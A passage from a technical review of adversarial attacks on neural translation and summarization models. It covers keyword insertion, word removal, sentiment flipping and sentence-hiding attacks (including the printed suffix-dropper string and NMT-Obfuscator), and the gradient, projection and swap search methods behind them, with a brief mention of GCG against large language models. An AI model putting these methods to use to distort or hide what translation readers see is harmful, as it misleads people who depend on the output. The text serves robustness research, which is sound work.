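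A less likely keyword should be harder to insert. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, the success rate for the 100th candidate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second. But they required the keyword to replace a particular word and the rest of the translation to stay close to the original. Sadrizadeh and colleagues had no such requirement, and their success rate in French rose from 76% for the second candidate to 86% for the 100th. When an attempt fails, their attack tries again with a weaker similarity term. It inserted the less likely words partly by changing the input more, since average similarity to the original sentence fell from 0.91 to 0.84. This doesn't explain why the second candidate was harder to insert than the 100th.

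Another problem with the second-most-likely keyword is that it may be a perfectly good translation. In the example Sadrizadeh and colleagues give, a politician demands that no money from a "rescue package" go to additional bureaucracy. The model translates "rescue package" into French as "plan de sauvetage", and the attacker wants "programme". Changing "bureaucracy" to "workforce" at the end of the sentence is enough to get "programme de sauvetage". The model is therefore sensitive to a change unrelated to the keyword, but a French reader learns the same thing about the package from either version.

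### When the chosen word comes from the input

In the same example, Seq2Sick changed "package" to "Programs", which the French model simply translated as "programmes". The attack that put "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a German translation similarly put "dog" into the English input, which became "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air at a moderately populated beach."

Cheng and colleagues say that their attack doesn't just insert the keyword into the source. They observe that the inserted words and the keywords tend to occur together in the training data, and suggest that the model has learned the association but attends to the wrong part of the text. Their three printed examples for "police arrest" support this only in part, because four of the six keywords in the summaries have a near-equivalent in the altered input. In the North Korea example, the altered text begins "north detectives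 is apprehended its fourth winter of chronic food shortages", and "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages" is a good summary of that text. In the second example, the attack changed "congolese rebels" to "nordic detectives", and the summary became "nordic police arrest ## in congo", where ## stands for a two-digit number. "Police" has a source here, but nothing in the altered text mentions an arrest, so the model made it up. In the third, the attack put "cops cops" into a sentence about Boris Yeltsin's respiratory infection, and the summary was "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". Here too, only "police" has a source in the altered text.

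Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how common this is. They ran Seq2Sick against an English-to-Chinese Transformer on 1,418 news sentences, with one keyword each, and it succeeded on 59.17% of them. In 44.22% of those successes, a check against a bilingual dictionary found a translation of the keyword in the altered English but not in the original. Excluding these leaves a success rate of about 33%. The true figure could be lower still, because a dictionary check finds direct translations, such as "dog" for "Hund", but may well miss looser matches, such as "detectives" for "police". Still, the attack did much better than replacing 30% of the input tokens at random, which never produced the keyword.

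Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, tried to turn a German output word into its antonym. Their attack replaced input tokens to minimize the cross-entropy of the antonym at the original word's position, until the model output the antonym. They prevented the attack from inserting the antonym or any of its listed synonyms, in English or German. On models trained to copy the Google, Bing and Systran translators, it succeeded on 87.5%, 79.5% and 77.0% of 200 sentences, respectively, and changed 10% to 13% of the tokens in the successful cases. These results are better evidence of translation errors than Seq2Sick's, although the attack could still insert related words that aren't synonyms.

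Anyone can get "Hund" into a German translation by writing "dog" in English, without access to the model or any mathematics. The attacker gains something only if readers of the two languages get different information. A high rate of keyword insertion shows that the search can control the output with few changes, but a model that translates everything correctly could also produce that rate.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes small changes to audio that make the Seamless Large model produce a chosen translation. How well these changes worked depended on the output language and hardly at all on the language of the speech. An attacker can make much smaller changes to audio or images than to text.

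### Removing a word or replacing it

In 2017, Facebook's translation system translated an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. No attacker was involved, but Ebrahimi and colleagues use the case to argue that some wrong words do far more damage than others. They designed two attacks on character-level translators, both aimed at a particular word in the output. One mutes the word by removing it from the translation, which could hide a name or change the meaning of a sentence by dropping "not" or "joked". The other replaces the word with one the attacker chooses.

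Let $J(x',w)$ be the negative log-probability that the model gives to the word $w$ at the relevant position after reading the altered input $x'$. To mute $w$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x'} J(x',w)$$

and to push $w'$ into its place, for

$$\min_{x'} J(x',w')$$

Neither loss includes the rest of the sentence, so only the success rule, the BLEU ratio mentioned earlier, protects it. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{\text{adv}}$ the new one, and $T_p$ the result of a perfect attack, which changes only the chosen word. The attack succeeds if

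$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T,T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T,T_p)}\geq\alpha$$

If an attacker wants to remove "london" from the earlier headline "police arrest two men in london", a perfect attack produces a translation with a BLEU score of 0.76 against the original. The new translation "police arrest two men in oslo" has that score, so the ratio is 1. "guards arrest two men in oslo" has a score of 0.51 and a ratio of 0.67, so it passes when $\alpha$ is 0.6 and fails when $\alpha$ is 0.7.

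Choosing edits by gradient helped much more here than in the untargeted attacks. Across French, German and Czech, successfully muting a word took an average of 1.5 to 1.9 character changes with gradients, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 with random edits. These averages include attacks that removed the word but damaged the rest of the translation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also prevented edits that produce another word in the vocabulary. For example, changing German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) would make "nude" a correct translation, so it would not reveal a model error. The edits they allowed are therefore misspellings, some of them severe. In one example, "Psychotherapeut" became "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English changed from "therapist" to "psychopath". A German reader could still work out the profession, so this is a real error. To replace "competition" with the 100th-most-likely word,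 "throwaway", the attack turned "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could recover the original word from that, so the model's only error was outputting a word the input didn't support, not failing to output "competition".

Removal therefore has the reverse of the keyword problem, since a word may disappear from the output when the attacker removes the corresponding word from the input. Wu and colleagues found this to be even more common. On their Transformer, replacing 30% of tokens at random removed the chosen word in 53.89% of cases, compared with 45.59% for the antonym attack of Wallace and colleagues, adapted for removal. But in 64% of the random attack's successes and 68% of the antonym attack's, the attack had also removed the corresponding word from the English input.

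Wu and colleagues then proposed a stricter test, in which the attacker may change only the words around the chosen source word. The attack succeeds if none of the word's dictionary translations appears in the output. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful. Their method, TWGA, learns a probability distribution over replacements for each of the other input tokens. One part of its loss lowers the logits of all the dictionary translations below those of competing tokens, and another uses two language models to favor fluent text.

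Under this test, TWGA succeeded on 82.82% of examples against an LSTM and 72.91% against the Transformer, editing about 12% of the input. A version of Seq2Sick adapted for removal succeeded on 57.68% and 47.19%, respectively, and random replacement succeeded on 14.85% and 10.60%. On a much larger set of 53,834 examples, TWGA succeeded against the Transformer 57.87% of the time.

These results come closer to showing that a translator mishandled a word it should have translated. But the surrounding text may still be poor. In a human evaluation of 100 successful examples, raters found 34% of TWGA's sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Wu and colleagues emphasize that 94% were not meaningless, but that figure includes the mediocre sentences, and the sentences are supposed to be fluent. A translator might also express the word correctly in a way that the dictionary doesn't list.

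### Changing the sentiment or topic

In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) present ACT, an attack designed to change the overall meaning of a translation. Inserting a keyword may leave most of a translation intact, and even a large fall in BLEU can occur without a change in meaning. ACT uses a classifier that labels translations, for example as positive or negative film reviews. The attacker changes the source sentence so that its translation gets a different label, while trying to preserve the source's original meaning.

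This creates a new risk, because the attack may fool the classifier and leave the translation essentially correct. ACT therefore stops only when it meets two conditions:

$$\text{BLEU}(y,y')<0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{i\neq c}w'_i-w'_c>2$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the translations before and after the attack, $c$ is the correct class, and $w'_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$ on $y'$. The first condition requires a substantial change to the translation, and the second requires the wrong class to have a clearly higher logit than the correct one. To decide which source words to replace, the attack removes each word in turn and measures how far $w'_c+3\,\text{BLEU}(y,y')$ falls. A word is a good candidate if it affects both the class and the translation. The replacements come from two existing attacks on text classifiers: TextFooler, which uses words with nearby embeddings, and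 BAE, which uses a language model's suggestions.

ACT needs access only to the translator's translations, not its parameters. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured success with a second classifier that the attack had not used. The table gives results for an English-to-French Marian model on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and on AG's News, which has four topics.

| Attack | SST-2 | MR | AG's News |
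|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.23% | 36.37% | 22.84% |
| ACT with BAE | 38.08% | 31.64% | 7.58% |
| TransFool | 10.21% | 10.56% | 3.30% |
| Attack by Michel and colleagues | 8.95% | 8.78% | 2.02% |
| Seq2Sick | 2.14% | 3.80% | not reported |

The bottom three attacks had no access to a classifier and were not designed to change the class, so ACT should beat them. Their low rates also show that an attack can badly damage a translation, as measured by BLEU, but rarely turn a positive review into a negative one.

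Using two stopping conditions raised the success rate as well as the damage. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required only a different label from the first classifier, the TextFooler version succeeded on 28.12% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 40.23% with both conditions. Presumably, more of those attacks exploited quirks specific to the first classifier. Choosing the new class in advance was harder. On AG's News, only 11.20% of attacks moved a translation into the "World" category, about half the rate for a change to any category. ACT also changes more of the input than most attacks covered so far. On this model, it changed 21% to 28% of the words with TextFooler and 13% to 15% with BAE.

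Some of its examples are clear mistranslations, because the edits don't affect the reviewer's opinion of the film. In one review, the attack changed "fact" to "circumstance" and "uses" to "used", but left alone the word "stale", which described the film. Marian's translation of "stale" changed from "sombre" (gloomy) to "stable". In another, the attack changed "the funniest thing in the world" to "the funniest one in the world". The multilingual model mBART50 then translated "startlingly unfunny comedy" as if the comedy were surprisingly fun.

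In other cases, the attack changed the opinion in the source. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the altered English source, only 72% of the sentences still had their original class. The rest are like writing "detectives" to get "police", since a negative translation of a negative sentence is correct. When they required the English to keep its class, the success rate fell from 40.23% to 33.92%. Most of the attack's success therefore doesn't depend on changing the opinion in the source, at least as measured by a classifier.

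Human judgments are harder to interpret. Three volunteers labeled each of the French translations from 80 successful attacks as positive or negative. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report 71.3% agreement and conclude that most translations had the sentiment that the classifier predicted. But they describe the figure as agreement with the labels in the original dataset, which would mean that most translations kept their original sentiment and the attack mostly fooled the classifier. Their conclusion makes sense only if that description is a mistake. Even then, more than a quarter of the successes did not change the sentiment for a human reader.

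### Making the model leave out a sentence

An attacker may also want to hide something from people who read only the translation. Wallace and colleagues looked for a phrase that makes a translation model drop whatever comes after it. They added seven random tokens to the end of an input, then optimized them to minimize the cross-entropy of the model's original translation. If the loss is low, the model translates the longer text as if nothing had been added. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to find one phrase that would work for all of them.

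The resulting "suffix dropper" was ", kostenfrei übrigens categories ņstrian hl SM". In April 2020, Wallace and colleagues tested it on Bing's English-to-German translator, using 100 inputs that combined ten harmless openings with ten endings such as "the secret code is HX532". In 76 cases, Bing dropped both the phrase and the ending, or replaced them with punctuation. The phrase is gibberish, so anyone who reads the English will notice it.

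Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, get a similar effect with one ordinary word. For instance, they followed a sentence about an outage of the NSA's website with "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone", where "Although" is the inserted word. Marian's French translation covered only the outage.

Let $x$ be the first sentence, $y$ its normal translation, $s$ the sentence to hide and $\omega$ the inserted token. The attack solves

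$$\min_{\omega}\; -\log P(y \mid x,\omega,s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{LM}}(x,\omega,s)<\beta$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the whole text under the language model GPT-2, and $\beta$ sets how natural the text must be. In practice, the attack moves the embedding of $\omega$ along the gradient, finds the 20 nearest real tokens, and keeps the one that GPT-2 finds most natural in context. It repeats this up to 100 times. It succeeds when the new translation differs from $y$ by at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions.

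Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested five sentences to hide, each appended to news sentences from the WMT14 test set.

| Sentence to hide | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's all fake | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| I planted the bomb | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| the secret code is HX532 | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| the revolution will begin at 6pm | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone | 58% | 14% | 58% |
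| Mean | 76% | 50% | 71% |

Longer sentences are generally harder to hide. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues separately tested increasingly long parts of one sentence about a guarded entrance, Marian's French model ignored them less and less often. But length isn't the only factor, since all three models dropped the sentence about the secret code less often than the one about the revolution, even though the code sentence has fewer words. This may be because "HX532" splits into several tokens that a translator normally copies unchanged.

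The five-token allowance could inflate the results for short sentences. A French translation of "it's all fake" may have only three or four tokens, so a model could translate it in full and the attack would still count as a success. This probably didn't happen often. Adding three words to a 27-word translation would lower its BLEU score against the original translation to about 0.9, but the successful attacks with this sentence averaged 0.96, the same as with the longer sentences on that model.

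To compare the two methods, Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran the suffix dropper separately on each input, with the same success rule. Its mean success rates were almost identical to those of NMT-Obfuscator, at 75%, 52% and 71%. But NMT-Obfuscator produced more fluent texts, with an average perplexity of 105, 93 and 97 on the three models, compared with 194, 162 and 187 for the suffix dropper. A filter that flags strange text would therefore be less likely to catch the texts from NMT-Obfuscator.

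The objection about "detectives" and "police" doesn't apply here, because the hidden sentence is still in the source in full and no reader of English would think that "Although" cancels it. A correct translation has to include it, so omission is stronger evidence of a fault in the model than most keyword results. However, Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report how often the same models skip the second sentence after a random word, or with no added word. Models trained mostly on single sentences may sometimes drop a second one without any attack, so only the increase over that baseline rate can be attributed to the inserted word.

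## Searching among discrete tokens: projection and gradient-guided swaps

The attacker has to find an input that scores well on the attack loss, but following the gradient moves the input embeddings to vectors that match no token. Attackers handle this in two main ways. Projection methods move the vectors freely and repeatedly replace them with real token embeddings. Swap methods keep the input as real tokens throughout and use the gradient to predict which replacement will improve the loss most.

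### Why rounding at the end fails

The obvious method is to minimize the loss as if any vector were allowed, then replace each resulting vector with the nearest real embedding. Gong and co-authors had used this method against text classifiers. When Cheng and colleagues tried it for keyword attacks on Gigaword, all 100 attempts failed to produce the keywords. Their own method, which replaces vectors with real embeddings during the search, nearly always succeeded with one keyword.

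A toy example shows how rounding can fail. Suppose an attacker may replace only "green" in "The green witch arrived" and wants the model to mistranslate "witch". The vocabulary has four tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, and the loss at a point $(a,b)$ is $(a-3)^2+10(b-1)^2$. The attack succeeds if the loss is below 5.

| Token | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| green (original) | (0, 0) | 19 |
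| pale | (1, 1) | 4 |
| loud | (3, 2) | 10 |
| wooden | (0, 3) | 49 |

Free optimization ends at (3, 1), where the loss is 0. The nearest token, "loud", is only one unit away, but rounding to it moves the vector in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss at "loud" is 10, so the attack fails. The attack would have succeeded with "pale", even though it is twice as far away.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues blame the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that points in a high-dimensional space tend to lie far apart. Cutting each of 16 dimensions in half creates 65,536 regions, more than the 58,100 tokens in the vocabulary mentioned earlier, and some of their summarizers used 300 dimensions. Free optimization will therefore usually stop far from any token. The errors can also add up, because a Gigaword text has about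 30 words and the optimization can move all of them.

### Rounding after every step

Projected gradient search rounds the vectors throughout the search:

1. Look up the embedding of each input token.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, including any penalties, and move every vector a short distance in the opposite direction.
3. Replace every vector with the nearest embedding of a real token.
4. Run the model on the new sentence and check whether the output meets the success rule. If it doesn't, go back to step 2.

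The search now computes each gradient at a sentence made of real tokens, so it never relies on a low loss that no sentence can achieve. Every vector moves in step 2, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues note that in TransFool most return to their original tokens in step 3. To find the nearest token, Cheng and colleagues use straight-line distance, whereas TransFool uses the smallest angle between vectors in a language model's embedding space.

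In the toy example, the gradient at "green" is (−6, −20). With a step size of 0.025, the vector moves from (0, 0) to (0.15, 0.5). This is still closest to "green", so the search returns to (0, 0), computes the same gradient and repeats the same step forever.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues prevent this by recording the sentences the search has already produced. They move the vectors to the projected embeddings only if the sentence is new. Here the sentence isn't new, so the search continues from (0.15, 0.5) and next reaches about (0.29, 0.75). That point is closer to "pale", which is new and has a loss of 4, so the attack succeeds.

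A search without this rule can also get stuck in a longer loop. With a step size of 0.15, the first step from "green" leads to (0.9, 3), which projects to "wooden". The next step leads to (0.9, −3), which projects back to "green". The rule doesn't help here, because the steps are too long and the vector swings further out each time. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that a larger step size raised the success rate of their keyword attack but made the altered sentences less similar to the originals.

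NMT-Obfuscator, the attack that hides a second sentence, avoids the problem differently. The algorithm that Sadrizadeh and colleagues published for it always continues the search from the unrounded vector and uses the nearby tokens only as candidates to test.

Cheng and colleagues found that a search often enters regions with few or no embeddings, where even the nearest token is far away. They added a penalty for this:

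$$\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|$$

Here $x_i+\delta_i$ is the altered vector at position $i$, and $W$ is the set of real embeddings. The term is called gradient regularization, although it penalizes distance, not the size of a gradient. It pulls each vector toward the nearest token embedding with constant strength.

The nearest token may be the wrong one, however, as at (3, 1) in the toy example, where the penalty pulls toward "loud". The penalty is also zero whenever every vector is a real embedding, which is the case at the start of each step in the published algorithm. It can therefore guide the search only if the software lets vectors leave the real embeddings for more than one step. Cheng and colleagues write that they tested the importance of each component, but their tables give no success rate without this term, so its contribution is unclear.

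### Estimating the effect of every swap

Swap methods avoid rounding because they consider only real tokens. The standard version comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news stories by topic. In one story about a South African township in "a mood of optimism", changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence.

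Their method treats the loss as if it were a straight line near the current input. If an attacker replaces the embedding $e_i$ with $\hat e$, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(\hat e)-L(e_i)\approx(\hat e-e_i)^\top\nabla_{e_i}L$$

The estimate subtracts the old embedding from the new one, multiplies the difference by the gradient component by component, and adds up the results. HotFlip expresses the same calculation with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the current character and 0 for all others. Michel and colleagues use the embedding form.

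One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position, and a matrix multiplication then gives the estimated loss for every possible swap. Computing the exact losses would take one forward pass per swap, or about 1.57 million passes for a 27-token sentence with a vocabulary of 58,100.

The toy example shows how the estimate can mislead. At "green", the gradient is (−6, −20), so the estimate for "pale" is 1 × (−6) + 1 × (−20) = −26. The attacker wants the largest decrease.

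| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| wooden | −60 | +30 |
| loud | −58 | −9 |
| pale | −26 | −15 |

The estimated ranking is the reverse of the true one. Increasing the second component lowers the loss at first, but beyond 1 the loss rises again. The straight-line estimate does not account for this rise, so it is most wrong about "wooden", whose second component is 3. In general, the estimate favors distant tokens, because it predicts a larger drop in loss for a longer move in a promising direction.

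Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimate when they extended HotFlip to translation. They used the gradient to choose one character change in every word of their German test sentences, then compared the predicted and actual increases in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the predictions varied less than the actual increases. They concluded that the estimate is good enough to rank changes. But each comparison used totals for a whole sentence, and longer sentences would tend to have larger totals on both measures. The correlation is therefore only indirect evidence that the estimate can pick the best of many swaps within one sentence.

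Most later attacks use the estimate only to make a shortlist. Wallace and colleagues compute the true loss for the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position and keep the best. They call a shortlist of at least 10 critical to strong results. In the toy example, an attacker with a shortlist of two would choose "loud", which fails, but a shortlist of three would include "pale". In one version of their attack, Michel and colleagues consider only the 10 nearest neighbors of the original word, partly because the straight-line assumption is more accurate over short distances. This would also favor "pale", the closest token to "green".

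Current attacks still shortlist replacements. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack on large language models by Zou and co-authors, ranks replacements by gradient and chooses among them by exact loss. Kalikman and colleagues build on it in their 2026 search for texts that are hard to translate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one, which avoids the backward pass. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to accept.

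### From one swap to several

The estimate covers one swap at a time, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of swaps. A greedy search makes the best single swap, recomputes the gradient for the new sentence, and repeats. An even faster "one-shot" attack uses a single gradient to choose the best change for every word, then makes all the changes at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues use it to generate examples during training, where speed matters most.

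Greedy search can miss swaps that work well only in combination. Suppose the loss is 10 and has to fall below 3. Swap A lowers it to 6 and swap B to 7, so greedy search chooses A. If the best follow-up to A gives 5 and the best follow-up to B gives 2, greedy search fails. A beam search with a width of two keeps both A and B after the first round, so it finds the successful pair. Beam search in decoding works the same way, but it keeps partial outputs instead of altered inputs.

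In the HotFlip experiments, the attack could change up to 10% of the characters. Within that limit, beam search with a beam size of 10 made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. Greedy search was less effective, especially at high confidence. The attack needed to change an average of 4.18% of the characters to cause an error with at least 50% confidence.

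With beam width $b$ and at most $r$ swaps, the search needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. For a beam of five and three swaps, that is about 15 of each. Scoring every swap exactly would take about 23.5 million forward passes for the 27-token sentence. HotFlip ranks the candidates in its beam by adding up the estimates for all swaps so far, so errors accumulate. In their translation attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead add the estimate for the next swap to the true loss after the previous swaps, and report better results.

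The same estimate can handle insertions, which HotFlip treats as a series of swaps because each later character in the word moves one place to the right. This makes insertions slower to evaluate, and the estimate has to cover several changes at once.

### What the searches cost and what they find

Cheng and colleagues describe projection as the bottleneck of their method because it compares each moved vector with every embedding in the vocabulary. They suggest speeding it up with approximate nearest-neighbor search. For 27 tokens, 58,100 vocabulary entries and 512 dimensions, a full comparison takes about 800 million multiplications. Ranking swaps takes about as many, since it multiplies the gradient at each position by the same embeddings. Michel and colleagues point out that this takes no more computation than calculating the logits in a forward pass. The number of rounds and the number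 of times the attack runs the model therefore affect the total computation more than the choice between projection and swaps.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues timed three attacks on an English-to-French Marian model, using an NVIDIA A100 processor. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the BLEU score by more than half.

| Attack | Search method | Success rate | Tokens changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
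| TransFool | projection | 69.4% | 13.9% | 26.5 seconds |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | projection | 27.0% | 14.0% | 38.9 seconds |
| Attack by Michel and colleagues | swaps among near neighbors | 36.5% | 19.2% | 1.5 seconds |

The swap attack was about 18 times as fast as TransFool and succeeded about half as often. The difference doesn't come from the search method alone. TransFool also computes gradients through a language model and runs for up to 500 rounds, while the swap attack considered only 10 replacements per word. Seq2Sick also uses projection and did worst, although it was built for other goals.

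Projection can change several tokens in one round, so it can reach combinations that a greedy search would have to build one swap at a time. But the gradient at each position estimates the effect of changing that token while the others stay the same, so two changes that would each lower the loss alone may raise it when combined.

A third approach optimizes probabilities instead of embeddings. TWGA, the word-removal attack by Wu and colleagues, gives every vocabulary entry $j$ a score $P_{ij}$ at each position $i$ of the input. It adds random noise $g_{ij}$ and applies a softmax:

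$$\Gamma_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((P_{ij}+g_{ij})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left((P_{iv}+g_{iv})/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the probability at each position falls on a single token. The probabilities $\Gamma_{ij}$ change smoothly with the scores, so the attack can adjust all the scores by gradient descent. To produce a sentence, it draws new noise and takes the most probable token at each position. It tries up to 100 such sentences and stops at the first success.

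Wu and colleagues compared all three approaches on their English-to-Chinese Transformer, allowing each attack to change only the words around the chosen source word. Targeted Flips is the attack by Wallace and colleagues.

| Attack | Search method | Success rate | Input edited | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Flips | swaps | 34.5% | 6.9% | 1,466 |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | projection | 47.2% | 14.6% | 264 |
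| TWGA | probabilities | 72.9% | 12.2% | 30 |

The swap attack edited the least but succeeded least often, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the heuristic rules that limit its replacements. It makes many queries because it checks the shortlist. With 50 candidates per position, a single swap in a 36-token sentence, the average length in this test, requires 1,800 evaluations. TWGA's low query count may include only the finished sentences it tries, not the runs that optimize the scores, in which case it understates the computation.

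Gradient-guided search needs fewer queries than random edits but doesn't always save time. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked translation models to remove words from the output, their gradient-guided search averaged 1,200 to 2,300 queries, compared with 6,100 to 8,900 for random edits. The running times were comparable because the gradient method also needs backward passes and has to sort its estimates.

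Strict limits on replacements can leave few successful attacks for either kind of search to find. HotFlip's word-level version allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, it fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, applied similar limits to gradient-guided swaps on an English-to-Russian Marian model. They measured how similar the altered input remained to the original, then subtracted the similarity between the two translations. A large difference means a small change to the input caused a large change in the output. At its best setting, the gradient attack scored 0.13 on this difference using chrF, compared with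 0.25 for random typos and swaps. They concluded that damage to the output is roughly proportional to the change in the input. However, their results apply to heavily restricted swaps, and TransFool, which used a different search and measure of success, did much more damage to a model of the same family.

### Turning the tokens back into text

All these searches edit a list of tokens, but a user submits text, which the translation system splits into tokens itself. The new split may not match the tokens the attacker chose. For example, one Google system split "feud" into "fe" and "ud". If an attacker replaces "ud" with "ast", the text reads "feast", which the system may store as a single token with its own embedding. The model would then receive an input the attacker never tested.

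Edits to pieces of words can also produce strings that aren't words. In one example from Burnyshev and colleagues, the gradient attack changed "miles to the gallon" to "miles to the ormoneon", and the Russian translation used the word for "hormone", which seems a reasonable interpretation of a damaged word.

Several attacks restrict replacements to reduce these problems. Burnyshev and colleagues discourage swaps between tokens that begin a word and tokens that continue one. Wu and colleagues forbid such swaps and also require the old and new tokens to match in capitalization. These rules preserve word boundaries but would still allow "feast". One version of Kalikman and colleagues' method chooses only whole words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens, which is safer but leaves far fewer replacements.

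The mismatch may not weaken attacks much on average. When Michel and colleagues attacked models that use word pieces, they joined the altered pieces into text and split it again. Their unrestricted attack still lowered chrF by roughly a quarter, about as much as it did for models that use whole words. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also describe the chance of a mismatch in TransFool as small, but they split every altered sentence again before computing their results. A success rate computed directly from the edited tokens could include attacks that fail when someone types the sentence.

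## Keeping the number of changed tokens small

Swap methods control the number of changed tokens directly, because the attacker can stop after one, two or three swaps. Projection methods move every input vector in every round, and any of them may end up at a new token. Attackers who use projection therefore usually add a penalty that keeps most tokens unchanged.

### The count and its substitutes

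Let $\delta_i$ be the change to the embedding of the $i$th input token. The attacker wants to keep down the number of tokens with a nonzero change:

$$R_{\text{count}}(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i\neq 0]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Gradient descent can't minimize the number of changed tokens. A change vector adds one to this count whether its length is 2 or 0.001, and shortening it makes no difference until its length reaches zero. The gradient is therefore zero at every changed token and doesn't exist at unchanged ones, so the attacker can't use it to choose which token to restore.

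A common substitute is the sum of squared lengths, $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2$. It is smooth, but Cheng and colleagues rejected it because it would leave almost every word with a nonzero change. They chose group lasso, the sum of the lengths themselves:

$$R_{\text{lasso}}(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta_i\|$$

The table compares the cost of moving two tokens by 1 each with the cost of moving one token by 2.

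| Penalty | Two moves of length 1 | One move of length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed tokens | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of squared lengths | 2 | 4 |
| Group lasso | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots of lengths | 2 | 1.41 |

The squared penalty is lower for two small moves than for one large move of the same total size, while group lasso penalizes both equally. But tokens rarely have equal effects on the output, and when their effects differ, group lasso favors moving the more effective token. Suppose an attack needs a total effect of 2, and token A contributes 1.1 for each unit it moves while token B contributes 1. Minimizing the sum of squares moves A by about 1.00 and B by about 0.90. Minimizing the group lasso penalty moves A by about 1.82 and leaves B unchanged.

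The two penalties differ most near zero. The squared penalty pushes a change toward zero less strongly as the change gets smaller, so it barely penalizes tiny changes. Group lasso pushes with the same strength at any length. Summing the square roots of the lengths would favor changing a single token even more, but that penalty isn't convex, so a search can more easily get stuck in a poor solution.

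### The shrinkage step

The group lasso penalty has a sharp corner at zero, so ordinary gradient descent can overshoot it. For example, if a vector has length 0.3 and the penalty moves it 0.5 toward zero, it ends up pointing the opposite way with length 0.2. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a proximal step, which handles the penalty separately from the attack loss.

Suppose the gradient step on the attack loss has left a change of $v$ at some position. The proximal step replaces $v$ with the vector $d$ that best balances closeness to $v$ against shortness:

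$$\min_d\;\tfrac12\|d-v\|^2+t\|d\|$$

The threshold $t$ is the step size multiplied by the weight of the penalty. Among all vectors of a given length, the closest to $v$ points in the same direction as $v$, so only the length $s$ remains to be chosen. The expression becomes $\tfrac12(s-\|v\|)^2+ts$, and its derivative is zero at $s=\|v\|-t$. If $v$ is shorter than $t$, that value is negative and the best possible length is zero. One formula covers both cases:

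$$d=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{t}{\|v\|}\right)v$$

With a threshold of $t = 0.5$, a vector of length 0.3 shrinks to zero and one of length 2 shrinks to 1.5. With the squared penalty $t\|d\|^2$, the same calculation divides every length by $1+2t$, so the two vectors would shrink to 0.15 and 1, and neither would ever reach zero.

Whatever the step size, an unchanged token starts to move only if its gradient is longer than the penalty weight $\lambda_1$. With step size $\eta$, the gradient step moves the token by $\eta$ times the length of its gradient, and the formula cancels this move unless it is longer than the threshold $\eta\lambda_1$.

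Cheng and colleagues' pseudocode differs from this procedure in three ways. It adds the gradient of the attack loss instead of subtracting it, shrinks the changes before the gradient step instead of after it, and leaves out the penalty on the distance to the nearest token. The plus sign is presumably a misprint, since it would make the attack worse. The penalty may have no effect even when it is included, as noted earlier.

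The order matters more. An unchanged token has a change of zero, so shrinking it first does nothing, and the gradient step can then move it by any amount. In that order, the penalty acts only on tokens that the attack has already changed. A version that matches the objective would repeat these steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the attack loss at every position, including the distance penalty if the search uses it.
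2. Set $v_i=\delta_i-\eta g_i$.
3. Multiply $v_i$ by $\max(0,\,1-\eta\lambda_1/\|v_i\|)$.
4. Add the result to the original embedding $x_i$, move to the nearest real embedding, and record its difference from $x_i$ as the new $\delta_i$.

### How much projection does by itself

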